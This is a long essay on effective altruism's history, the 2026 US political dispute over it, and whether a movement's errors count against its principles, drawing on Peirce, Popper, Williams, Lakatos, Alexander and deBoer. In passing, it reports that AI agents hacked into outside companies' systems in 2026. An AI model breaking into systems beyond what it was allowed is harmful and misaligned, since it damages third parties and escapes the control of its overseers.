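# Effective altruism and fallibilism: when a movement's errors count against its principles

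## What effective altruism is and why its errors are under debate

Effective altruism is both a set of ideas about how to help others as much as possible with the time and money one has, and the movement of people and organisations that try to act on those ideas. They use evidence and explicit reasoning to compare charities, careers and causes by how much good each does. The movement took shape around 2010, mostly in Oxford and the United States. It has since directed large sums to malaria prevention and other health programmes in poor countries, to farm-animal welfare, and to research on keeping advanced AI under control.

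Effective altruism has also made serious mistakes. The best known concerns Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and for a time the movement's most celebrated donor, whom a US jury convicted of fraud. In the autumn of 2026 effective altruism became a national political issue in the United States, and many critics took its members' failings as grounds for dismissing its ideas too. Whether that follows depends largely on what the critics are rejecting.

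### Origins and growth

Levov reports in *Getting Good* (2026) that most effective altruists trace their ideas to one essay, Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). Singer, an Australian philosopher, argued that anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant ought to do so, whether the victim is a child drowning in a nearby pond or a family starving abroad.

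Organisations came much later. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, started GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the few that, by its estimates, do the most good per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, dates the movement from that pledge. 80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, followed in 2011. Its staff study which careers do the most good.

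None of these groups used the term "effective altruism" yet. In October 2011 MacAskill wrote to his colleagues at 80,000 Hours that they needed a name for people who set out to lead high-impact lives. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), two months of brainstorming and polling left 15 candidates, including the Alliance for Rational Compassion and the Effective Utilitarian Community, and voters chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ord, MacAskill and two colleagues launched the centre in February 2012 and put Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours under it.

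Much of the movement's later growth came from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They worked with GiveWell on a project that became a separate foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. They have given more than $1 billion through it, according to New Humanist. The foundation reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). Other funders have since joined, and in 2025 six grantmakers sympathetic to the movement gave a total of $1.25 billion, according to Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*.

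The movement took on more causes as its money grew, though animals were among them from the outset, as even a hostile essay, *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, acknowledges. Its work on pandemics and AI owes much to longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. By 2022 longtermism had reached electoral politics. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes Carrick Flynn as the movement's first political candidate. He ran for Congress in Oregon on preventing pandemics and other disasters. Many Oregonians found his platform far-fetched even in the middle of a pandemic, and he lost the Democratic primary.

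Some critics see deception in this history. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* charges that the movement advertised itself with evidence-based charities for the global poor and then led its recruits to fears about AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP in November 2026 that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). This only partly answers the charge, since a movement could spend most of its money on health and still steer most of its new members towards AI.

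### One name for three things

Such charges are hard to judge partly because "effective altruism" can mean a principle, a collection of recommendations or a group of people. Those who argue about it often switch between these meanings without saying so.

The core principles of effective altruism are the general claims that the rest of it builds on. The central one is that people should use a carefully chosen share of their resources to help others, and use it where it helps most. This principle doesn't specify any charity, country or technology.

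Applied conclusions are specific recommendations, such as giving to a charity that hands out bednets or taking a job in AI safety. They rest on the core principle and some further assumptions, and people usually disagree about the assumptions. The case for bednets depends on how many malaria deaths the nets prevent and what they cost to deliver. The case for AI safety work depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is and whether one more researcher or grant would reduce that likelihood. Someone can accept the principle and give to the bednet charity but think the argument about AI is mistaken. People also change their minds about conclusions. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the movement's New York conference in October 2026, told AFP that the turn to AI had at first put him off and that he now thought he had been "totally wrong about it".

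The community is the people and organisations that identify with effective altruism. Singer puts the number of people in the tens of thousands. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of respondents leaned left, 68.8% were men and 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4. The community has conferences, grantmakers and many websites, but no leader or official spokesperson, so nobody can answer for all of it.

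Some writers keep these meanings apart. *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, a critique in The New Atlantis, first sets aside a "Normie EA", the part that would seem sane to ordinary people who want better guidance on giving, and then turns to the parts that seem strange. *The sad decline of effective altruism* attacks the community in the name of its own original idea, complaining about falling intellectual standards and conferences in five-star tropical hotels. Writing from inside the movement, Olvera (2026) complains in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that outsiders judge it by its loudest minority, and that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone.

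Defenders can abuse this kind of distinction. If they can attribute every embarrassment to "the community" or "a mistaken application", nothing could ever count against their principle.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

The public quarrel began over AI policy and had little to do with charity. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, described a $1 billion effort by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" to turn Americans against the technology, as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). In September 2026 several heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies. Trump responded by calling the whole danger a hoax.

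In the middle of that month, the US Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described the post as part of a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. According to Scribner, the administration's stated reason is that effective altruists' outlook on AI would let China get ahead. Forlini instead argues that opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit a much broader public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

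*Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. The adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. The memo mixes up all three meanings of the movement's name. The complaint about foreigners targets impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them and wherever they live. The complaints about shrimp and machine minds target applied conclusions, which depend on disputed assumptions about what can suffer. A passage on "the Anthropic knot" is about people, and lists Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and her husband, Karnofsky of GiveWell. Both Amodeis reject the label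 of effective altruist.

Taken literally, the complaint about foreigners misdescribes impartiality, which ranks nobody's interests above anyone else's. But a reader who believes that fellow citizens have a stronger claim will experience equal treatment as a demotion, and this is a disagreement about principle. *Misanthropic Altruism* makes the objection more carefully. It argues that human obligations, like love, are local and embodied, and that effective altruists are wrong to treat a preference for one's own daughter over a distant stranger as a defect left over from evolution. Other attacks from the right were cruder. AFP quotes the New York Post's "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller's "The AI Doomsday Cartel". The attacks went on for months, and Atwell's column *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026) appeared on the conservative site Townhall on 6 December.

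Critics on the left mostly had a different target. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, argues that Trump has picked the wrong fault and that the movement's excesses go far beyond gloom about AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, says that rich people in Silicon Valley took up the movement because it gave them a justification for hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that a movement which promised to widen the circle of moral concern now sends more and more of its money to its own members. These charges concern who holds the ideas and what they do with them. Davis's in particular would leave the core principle intact, because he is complaining that effective altruists have failed to live up to it. *Against 'Effective Altruism'*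 criticizes the ideas themselves. It attributes the trouble partly to consequentialism, the theory that judges acts by their outcomes, which many on the left think draws attention away from politics.

Effective altruism also had admirers that autumn. In October The Economist put it on the cover as "this century's biggest idea". The issue included an editorial, a long report and a reply by MacAskill, as Puel recounts in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* (2026). In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), Singer cites polling by The Economist that showed majority support for the movement among people familiar with its tenets.

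Such a figure should be treated cautiously, because people overstate what they have heard of. When Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults in early 2025, 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but the researchers estimated that only 1–2% really had. An earlier YouGov poll of 1,000 people put familiarity at 22%. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* argues that this is very unlikely, because its analysts' own strictest checks had once cut a similar claimed figure from 19% to 2.6%. If 2.6% of YouGov's respondents knew the term, that would be only 26 people, rather than the 220 counted as familiar. Unless pollsters explain the ideas first, a majority "among those familiar" could be the view of a small and unusual group, or largely of people who are guessing.

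Singer published his own reply to the administration on 20 October. He wrote that effective altruists have directed $1.4 billion through GiveWell and similar evaluators to charities "expected to save over 340,000 lives", while the government attacking them has cut aid to the world's poorest people. He added that effective altruists had warned about AI a decade before its agents began to break into outside systems, and that he is not an "AI doomer" himself. Much of this defends the community's record and one of its conclusions. A critic who thinks charity should begin with fellow citizens could accept all of it and still reject impartiality.

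Leading members spoke more mildly to AFP in November. Robinson conceded that their ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them in good faith, and said the scrutiny was a chance to explain them better. He thought the movement was recovering after several hard years following the collapse of FTX. It may soon have far more money to spend. Puel cites a TechCrunch estimate that Anthropic, which recently listed its shares, could send as much as $156 billion towards philanthropy, and he sees the movement's influence behind that figure.

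### Three questions

We first need to settle whether effective altruism's errors count against its principles. In 2026, critics readily drew conclusions about the worth of its ideas from the conduct of donors or from forecasts about AI, and defenders did the same from lives saved. Both sides need an account of when a failure in practice is evidence against the principle behind it.

People also disagree about whether the principles bind everyone. Singer's argument applies even to people who feel no tie to strangers or whose neighbours give nothing. The Americans who put citizens first and the writer who puts a daughter first deny that any such general duty exists, or at least that it requires so much.

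Finally, a donor who accepts the duty still has to ask whether the figures are reliable. Singer's two numbers work out to roughly $4,100 per life. He writes that the charities are "expected" to save those lives, while Olvera, giving the same total, writes that the movement "has saved" them. The expected number of lives saved is a model's estimate, so anyone about to give $4,100 has reason to ask how wrong it could be.

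## Acting on beliefs that may be wrong

Fallibilism is the view that any of our beliefs could be mistaken, but that we may still know things and act on them. A donor can't rule out that a $4,100 gift will save nobody, just as people can't rule out error in most other things they act on, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a weather forecast. Critics of effective altruism appeal to fallibilism when they accuse the movement of overconfidence, and members do so when they praise one another for changing their minds.

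### Fallibilism and its neighbours

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "fallibilism" in the nineteenth century. He wrote that human knowledge "always swims, as it were, in a continuum of uncertainty". In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution* he uses an example from physics to answer the complaint that the gap between extremely strong evidence and certainty is too small to matter. Experiments had confirmed the laws of mechanics with great accuracy, but they could never show that the laws held exactly. People who overstated this evidence slightly, by assuming the laws were exact, went on to conclude that the universe was one vast machine in which even human consciousness had no influence on anything.

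In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, Stephen Hetherington defines fallibilism more precisely as the view that all beliefs are, at best, only fallibly justified. However good someone's evidence is, and however carefully she weighs it, there is still room for rational doubt. This is a claim about the support for beliefs, so it doesn't imply that any of them are false. Since "2 + 2 = 4" cannot be false, Hetherington applies fallibilism to arithmetic by looking at how a person came to believe it. A pupil who learned the sum by rote from an unreliable teacher has a true belief, but she got it by a method that can produce false ones.

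Most philosophers who study knowledge accept that we are fallible but reject the sceptics' conclusion that nobody knows anything. They think a true belief can be knowledge even if the support for it falls short of proof. For example, a student who worked hard, felt confident in an exam and has done well in similar ones can know that she passed, if she did, although her evidence does not guarantee it. Rescher (1998), in *Fallibilism*, likewise holds that scientific knowledge is available but always provisional. Kyriacou (2023), in *How Not to Be a Fallibilist*, objects that this reasoning is circular because fallibilists assume from the start that people know a great deal, and biased intuitions then seem to confirm it. He may be right about the word "know", but a donor would still have to choose between charities on evidence that falls short of proof.

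*Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013), a guide to an essay that the philosopher Karl Popper added to *The Open Society* in 1962, gives his definition of relativism. A relativist thinks the choice between competing theories is arbitrary, either because there is no objective truth or because nobody can choose rationally between them. Popper thought fallibilism ruled this out, because nobody can be mistaken unless there is a truth to be mistaken about. He thought the same of moral standards. He believed that people have something like an intuition of right and wrong and can hardly do without it, but he warned that it "often leads us astray in the most dangerous manner".

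People also confuse fallibilism with a modest tone. *Epistemic Fallibilism* quotes the philosopher Adam Leite, who describes a fallibilist attitude as being open to the possibility of error and willing to give opposing arguments a fair hearing. Someone who often says "I could be wrong" may still lack both. According to *The Ethical Roots of Karl Popper's Epistemology*, Popper argued forcefully and did not change his mind easily on important issues. He admired Einstein for committing to regard his own theory as untenable if it failed certain tests.

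### Why doubt does not favour doing nothing

Someone who hears that a charity's figures could be wrong may decide to keep the money. That decision also rests on beliefs that could be wrong, perhaps that the charity does little good or that strangers have no claim on one's savings. Since the possibility of error applies to both giving and not giving, it can't count in favour of either. Peirce had a similar complaint about philosophers who resolve to doubt everything at once. As *The Importance of Being Earnest* explains, people who cast doubt on all their beliefs do not seriously challenge any of them.

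Doubts that bear on one option more than the other can change the decision. A donor might learn, for example, that families leave the bednets in their wrappers, or that a programme is driving local clinics out of business. The size of the doubt also matters. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the $4,100 estimate is right and a 50% chance that the nets save nobody, she should expect to pay $8,200 per life, which may still seem a very good use of money. If she thought the charity might kill people, she would have to subtract the expected deaths, and keeping the money could be the better choice. Some philosophers argue that the long-run effects of our actions leave us with no usable view of their total value, but they give specific reasons for this and don't rely on the mere possibility of error.

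Many of Popper's followers would object to turning doubts into probabilities. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, one side of an exchange about effective altruists' methods, attacks Toby Ord's estimate of about a 50% chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within a century. The author argues that another expert could reply "0.00001%" and nobody would have learned anything, because neither number comes from data. The author proposes that people think up options, criticize each one as hard as they can, and act on whichever survives. When a friend asked whether to quit his job, the author suggested going part-time or taking a leave of absence, options that a calculation comparing only "quit" and "stay" would have missed.

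The complaint about uncheckable numbers is fair. But criticism alone often won't settle a choice between two decent charities, because both will survive it, and the donor then needs to know how much more good one does than the other. Both methods treat doing nothing as another option to examine. The author first decided to do nothing about the dangers of AI, then abandoned that decision because other people had successfully criticized it.

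Peirce would probably have used neither method in an emergency. He thought that in vital practical matters people should rely on instinct and common sense rather than scientific theorizing. But common sense has a terrible record on some of the largest moral questions.

### Wrongs that a society does not see

Evan Williams starts from that record in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). He argues that our own society is probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. He calls such a wrong a moral catastrophe if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), happens on a large scale, and is the shared responsibility of many members of society.

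Williams argues by induction from past societies to ours. Nearly all of them oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, exploited foreigners, or routinely tortured prisoners, and many of the people responsible sincerely believed they were right. The Romans thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Like them, we can see how much moral progress we have made but not how much remains. Some generation may eventually get everything right, but Williams expects its parents to have got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. The argument relies on our own verdicts about the past, which may be wrong, but if they are, our moral judgement is already faulty.

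In the disjunctive argument, which doesn't depend on history, Williams asks readers to imagine a society organized exactly as they think best, and then to count the ways it could still be terribly wrong. It might be mistaken about who matters morally, what harms them, how to punish, or how much it owes to the poor or to future generations. Suppose someone is 95% confident that each of 15 practices is not catastrophic, and that the 15 judgements are independent. Her confidence that none of them is catastrophic should then be 0.95^15, or about 46%, so she should be about 54% confident that at least one is.

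That figure depends on how the possible errors are related and how likely each one is. Some exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently, and this raises the total. Fifteen mutually exclusive risks of 5% add up to 75%. Correlated errors lower it. If either all 15 practices were catastrophic or none were, the chance of a catastrophe would be just 5%. The 5% for each practice is also only an illustration. At 1% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 14%, although with a hundred independent risks of that size it would be 63%. Williams thinks a full list would have far more than 15 items, some of them much likelier than 5%. Nobody knows the exact probability, but we would have to be very confident in our practices to think it small.

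The argument requires moral facts for a society to get wrong, and Williams says he is writing for people who accept that there are such facts. A commenter on *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a recent restatement of the argument, does not accept this. The commenter writes that people a century from now may condemn us, but "there's no one true reference frame". For a relativist like this, our descendants would merely have different values from ours. Williams answers with the case of a Nazi who sincerely believed he was improving the world. If the Nazi's sincerity did not make his actions right, a person can do great wrong while following the moral views of his time.

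Williams next asks what to do about a catastrophe that nobody has identified. A society can hedge against only some possible errors, as people do when they give up meat in case animals matter. Fighting too many foreign wars could be the catastrophe, but so could failing to rescue people from tyrants. Precautions against one error use up resources needed for another, and nobody can take precautions against an error that no one has thought of. Doing as little as possible doesn't help, because some of the possible catastrophes are failures to act, such as failing to give more aid to the more than a billion people who are desperately poor or horribly oppressed. So a person who keeps her money because her moral views may be mistaken could be taking part in the wrong she is worried about.

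Williams recommends instead that societies get better at finding and fixing their mistakes. Finding them takes science as well as philosophy, and the results have to reach people who can use them. A philosopher may know that we should protect conscious beings, and a biologist may know that dolphins are conscious, but this won't help dolphins if neither reaches the fishing industry. Fixing mistakes takes flexibility, so Williams wants societies to save money for moral emergencies and avoid commitments that are hard to undo. His worst example of such a commitment is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. He prefers laws that expire unless people who have lived under them vote to keep them.

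He is ready to accept large sacrifices for this, including more austere lives and less privacy, and he admits that such measures might also be wrongs that someone has to reverse. He also insists that a society that prepares well to notice and correct its wrongs is still guilty of them until it stops committing them.

### What a fallibilist can ask of a movement

Effective altruists know this argument well, and the EA Handbook (2015), a collection of readings for newcomers, links to Williams's paper. But a movement can also go wrong without noticing, and Popper's fallibilism owed a lot to his time in the communist movement. In 1919, as a teenager in Vienna, he supported a communist demonstration at which police killed several young workers. When he went to the party's headquarters, its leaders regarded the deaths as unavoidable and even useful, since they would make other workers angrier.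 *The Ethical Roots of Karl Popper's Epistemology* quotes his later account of why he hadn't left sooner. He had noticed faults in the theory and the party but had suppressed his doubts out of loyalty. Each compromise made the next one easier, because he wanted to believe that the cause was good enough to justify the sacrifices he had already made.

Elliot Temple, a former student of the Popperian physicist David Deutsch, thinks effective altruists have too little protection against this kind of error. He asked members how they resolve disagreements rationally. One listed informal good habits, such as taking strange ideas seriously, seeking the truth and being open to criticism. Temple replied that all of these amount to trying to be rational or trusting oneself to be. We don't accept that from government officials. Even honest officials are sometimes biased without knowing it, so we bind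 them with written laws that apply all the time. Temple wants individuals and organisations in the movement to publish policies on how they will handle debate and criticism, and to commit to following them. He considers this especially important for rules about which critics to ignore, because a bad rule can shut out a whole class of objections without anyone noticing.

His best point is that people make exceptions to their rules when they feel strongly that a rule shouldn't apply, which is also when they are most likely to be biased. Someone who follows good rules 99% of the time may therefore overestimate how well they protect her judgement. It would be roughly 99% protected if she chose the exceptions at random. The same member had listed, as an advantage, that effective altruists share similar goals and so waste little energy on preventing corruption. Temple answered that people who run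 charities need watching like anyone else.

Temple offers no evidence that groups with written debate policies reach more accurate conclusions, and he concedes that badly written policies can do more harm than good. His later experience also counts against relying on debate. *I Changed My Mind about Error-Correcting Debate, Misogyny and More* (Temple, 2026) describes how he was wrong for years about pesticides, nutrition and how common sexism is, although he was always willing to debate. When he said on discussion forums that sexism was rare and nobody contradicted him, he assumed that nobody had evidence against it. He now thinks many people had such evidence and kept it to themselves. He changed his mind about pesticides only after reading *Silent Spring*, a book he had expected to be bad. So a public promise to answer critics may achieve little if the people with the relevant evidence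 stay silent, and a lack of objections is only weak evidence that an organisation is right.

Schnieders (2023), in *Beyond Good Intentions*, draws on Popper more directly. He accuses effective altruists of being so confident in their own reasoning that they have no mechanisms for correcting errors. His models for error correction are free speech and democracy. He argues that the point of democracy is to let voters remove bad leaders and change bad laws without violence, rather than to pick the best leaders. Effective altruism does look weak by this standard, because nobody can vote out a billionaire who pays for much of its work, and a movement without a leader has nobody to remove when things go wrong. Members can leave and donors can give elsewhere, but this corrects an error only if enough of them do it. Schnieders is still wrong that the movement has no mechanisms for correcting errors.

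### Inviting criticism and changing course

Many organisations in the movement keep public pages listing their past mistakes. In 2022 the movement's main online forum ran a $120,000 contest for criticism of leading views, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays challenging its views on AI. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the movement's more persistent academic critics, cites both contests in *Getting it right (Part 4)* as evidence that effective altruists handle criticism remarkably well. He counts at least 115 forum posts that discuss his work. When he asked Manifund, a funder close to the movement, for money to run his critical blog, it gave him twice what he had asked for within a day.

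Thorstad's praise rests on a theory of reasoning from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. On this theory, people reason mainly to defend what they and their group already believe, so they are bad at finding their own mistakes but much better at recognizing someone else's good argument. Groups can therefore reason well if their members really disagree and can do so in public. Like-minded groups will instead argue themselves into more extreme and more confident views. Thorstad adds that not everyone has been welcomed warmly and that many critics feel badly treated. His own treatment is also a favourable case, since the movement's funders chose to support him. Critics who failed to win such support would be better placed to say how open the movement is.

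*Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* defends the movement's reasoning from an insider's perspective. Its author, a blogger who now works for the research group Forethought, used to wonder whether effective altruists had examined their main ideas properly or had picked them up from one another. Getting to know leading figures such as MacAskill and Ord removed that doubt. The blogger writes that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* took more than a decade of full-time work, and that listeners should assume both men have thought carefully about the claims they make in talks. This account is good evidence of the two men's intelligence and effort, but it is also a clear example of what Temple warns against, because the blogger's confidence rests on trust in particular people. If MacAskill and his colleagues share an assumption, more years of work by the same circle may not reveal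 it.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 tested these habits, only months after the forum had asked for criticism. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer (2023) recalls a Halloween gathering just before the collapse, where someone joked that the best costume for an effective altruist would be a crypto crash, and everybody laughed. She had been warning for some time that the movement was becoming insular and overconfident. The episode shows that a movement can pay for criticism and still be badly exposed to a danger that its members are joking about. It doesn't show that effective altruists ignored a critic who had uncovered the fraud, since Cremer accepts that her warnings were too general to count as a prediction.

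A better test is whether anyone changed course. In *Examples of someone admitting an error or changing a key conclusion*, Lizka (2022) asked forum users for cases, and they suggested a fair number. The charity Evidence Action had closed No Lean Season, a programme that helped poor rural workers in Bangladesh migrate for seasonal jobs. Anima International had suspended its campaign against the sale of live fish in Poland. Joseph Carlsmith had raised his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%. Ajeya Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040.

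These are real changes, and two of them ended or suspended work that people had spent years on. But members chose which cases to put forward, and few of the changes seem to have come from outside critics. The two AI forecasts moved towards greater concern, as much of the movement was already doing. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger sympathetic to the movement, records on his *Mistakes* page that a friend persuaded him to withdraw an exaggerated claim from his defence of it. Counting reversals isn't enough, because critics are often wrong and a group that gave way to every objection would never finish anything. It is more useful to ask whether an organisation has decided in advance what would make it stop.

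Students for High-Impact Charity, another of the cases on the forum, came close to this. It gave 106 workshops to 2,580 participants at 40 institutions, mostly high schools. Students were engaged and teachers sent encouraging feedback, which would have been enough to keep many projects going. But the organisers had also chosen to measure whether students signed up for a more advanced programme afterwards. Too few did, so the organisers shut the project down. They were correcting an applied conclusion, that school workshops were a good use of their time, and nearly all the others on the list were correcting applied conclusions too. None of them was deciding whether to give up the core principle, and disappointing workshop results would have given them little reason to.

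## Telling a movement's principles apart from its conclusions and its members

Disappointing school workshops gave people little reason to doubt effective altruism's core principle, but it is harder to tell which beliefs other failures count against. To work that out, we need to know how the movement's claims depend on one another and which of them a person must accept to be an effective altruist.

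### The tower of assumptions

In *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*, Scott Alexander compares the movement's claims to the floors of a tower, each resting on the ones beneath it. The whole tower falls if critics destroy the foundation, but the lower floors still stand if they destroy only the top one.

The lowest floor in the essay is a commitment to give some time or money to people in need, perhaps only in one's own country. The giving has to be systematic and considered, so donating spare change in response to a supermarket advertisement doesn't count. One floor up, people give about 10% of their income to help people in poor countries. A higher floor holds ordinary animal causes, such as ending factory farming. The top floor holds ideas that most outsiders find bizarre, such as wiping out predators for the sake of their prey, which Alexander doubts many effective altruists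 believe. He tells anyone who dislikes one floor to go down to the next and act on that.

He then considers the sentence "I think AI risk is stupid, so I'm against effective altruism." Both halves might be true, he writes, but the second doesn't follow from the first. Someone who thinks AI is harmless may have other good reasons to reject effective altruism, but her view of AI gives her no reason to stop buying bednets. Alexander compares her to an atheist who calls Christianity stupid because one English Bible contains translation errors. A Christian could use another Bible, and would suspect that the atheist's real objection was something else.

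Suppose a woman is 95% sure that people should use a considered share of their resources to help others. If that is right, she thinks there is a 90% chance that strangers abroad count as much as neighbours and that the money should go wherever it helps most. If both claims are right, she thinks there is a 70% chance that protecting future generations from catastrophe is a top priority. If all of that is right, she thinks there is a 40% chance that AI safety work is the best way to protect them. Each claim depends on the ones before it, so she has to multiply the probabilities. Her confidence is 0.95 in the first claim, 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 in the second, 0.60 in the third and 0.24 in the fourth. She thinks the argument for AI safety work probably fails, but she is still 86% confident that she should help strangers wherever her money does the most good. If a critic convinces her that the AI conclusion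 wouldn't follow even if the earlier claims were all true, the last figure drops to zero and the other three don't change.

A false conclusion can still count against the claims beneath it. Suppose she learned that the top floor was false, but not why. The fault could lie in any of the four claims, so she should trust each of the lower floors less. Her confidence in the lowest floor would fall from 0.95 to 0.93, and in the floor just below the top from 0.60 to 0.47. The drops would be much larger if the floors were more tightly connected. If she had put the chance of the AI conclusion, given the claims beneath it, at 0.99 instead of 0.4, then finding it false would cut her confidence in the floor below from 0.60 to less than 0.02. So an absurd conclusion is good evidence against a principle that leads to it, but poor evidence if people reach it only by adding assumptions they could just as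 well drop.

Alexander's picture also makes the movement look tidier than it is. Worries about AI don't rest on concern for farm animals, so the two belong in separate wings of the tower. People can even worry about AI without accepting the ground floor, since someone with no interest in strangers may fear AI for her own children's sake. Olvera writes that many people now join AI safety work because they care about AI and its risks, and that it is becoming a separate movement. The 0.24 in the example is therefore the chance that one altruistic chain of reasoning holds, and the danger itself could be much more likely than that.

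### Lakatos's hard core

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a more exact account of which beliefs people give up when something goes wrong. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he was writing about science, and he thought we should judge whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share some basic claims. Scientists in a programme decide not to let contrary evidence count against those claims, which he called the hard core. Instead, they revise further assumptions, which he called the protective belt.

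When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted path, they kept Newton's laws and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets. They worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Mercury strayed too, and astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's replaced it. In both cases the astronomers protected the hard core, Newton's laws, and it was reasonable to try. Lakatos judged a programme by what its revisions achieve. A programme makes progress if its revisions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. It degenerates if its supporters only patch it after each failed prediction.

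Effective altruists have similarly kept their core principles while revising their recommendations. In its early years, 80,000 Hours encouraged people to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. MacAskill reports in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) that its staff came to think they had promoted this too heavily, and that they now recommended it as a long-term path for only about 15% of altruistic graduates who could be happy in many careers.

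The comparison breaks down because effective altruism's core is a moral principle. Newton's laws, together with the positions of the planets, predict where Uranus will be. "People should help others where it helps most" doesn't predict anything, so no observation can contradict it in the way that Mercury's orbit contradicted Newton. If bednets turned out to be useless, effective altruists would have to change charities, but they wouldn't have learned that helping people is wrong. We can still ask whether their revisions lead them to good opportunities that others had missed or only explain away bad results, but this tests their judgement more than their principle.

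Rival moral outlooks also lack the common ground that let astronomers choose between Newton's theory and Einstein's. Someone who thinks that charity should repair injustices committed by her own country will not change her mind because another approach saves more lives per dollar. A movement that acts on a mistaken assumption may also do harm before revising it, whereas astronomers could search for Vulcan for decades without hurting anyone.

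### DeBoer's shell game

In *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*, written soon after Bankman-Fried's conviction, the Marxist essayist Freddie deBoer accuses effective altruists of playing a shell game with their ideas. He argues that everyone who sincerely tries to be charitable shares the movement's stated aim of doing as much good as possible, so this aim is no more a philosophy than "do politics good" is a political platform. He grants that some of what effective altruists recommend is good, such as preventing malaria, but people with no connection to the movement recommend that too. He considers the ideas peculiar to effective altruists mad or repugnant: debates about whether termites are sentient, an obsession with an AI apocalypse, and plans to drive predators to extinction. He concludes that the movement adds nothing good of its own, and he would keep the malaria charities without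 it.

In *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, Alexander replies with a definition of an effective altruist that most people don't meet. An effective altruist aims to give a fixed and considered share of her income, or takes a job in a charitable field. She thinks about which charities matter most as seriously as a hedge fund manager thinks about stocks, preferably with some rough arithmetic. And she does these things instead of just calling them obvious. Alexander guesses that fewer than a tenth of people do the first and fewer than a tenth of those do the second, so fewer than one person in a hundred does both. He has no data for this, but he doesn't need exact figures to show that agreeing with an aim differs from acting on it. He points out that everyone wants to end homelessness but few people run shelters or hold donation drives, and that nobody accuses a Coalition to End Homelessness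 of claiming credit for a common opinion. He compares the movement to Alcoholics Anonymous, because its pledges and habits help people do what they already say they want to do.

DeBoer is also wrong that nobody could object to the aim, because he objects to it himself. At the end of his essay he promises to keep opposing the idea that charitable money spent on the arts, culture and beauty is misspent. Anyone who has to give a fixed sum where it helps most will usually have to choose fighting malaria over funding the opera, and deBoer doesn't accept that. *Freddie deBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism*, a reply to an earlier version of his argument, makes the related point that most people find it strange that a $50 cheque could do more for someone 5,000 miles away than for the local children's hospital.

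Alexander's other reply is that removing everything people agree on from any movement always leaves controversial parts that many people hate. Environmentalism without clean water and national parks, for instance, would be reduced to its most disputed proposals. DeBoer gets to the mad ideas by this kind of removal, which shows that they are unpopular, but he still has to show that each of them is wrong. The AI warnings are a bad example for him. In late 2023 he could dismiss them as a "nerd fantasy land", but by September 2026 even heads of AI companies were asking for slower development. This shows that an idea can be peculiar to a small movement and still be worth taking seriously, though it doesn't prove that an apocalypse is coming.

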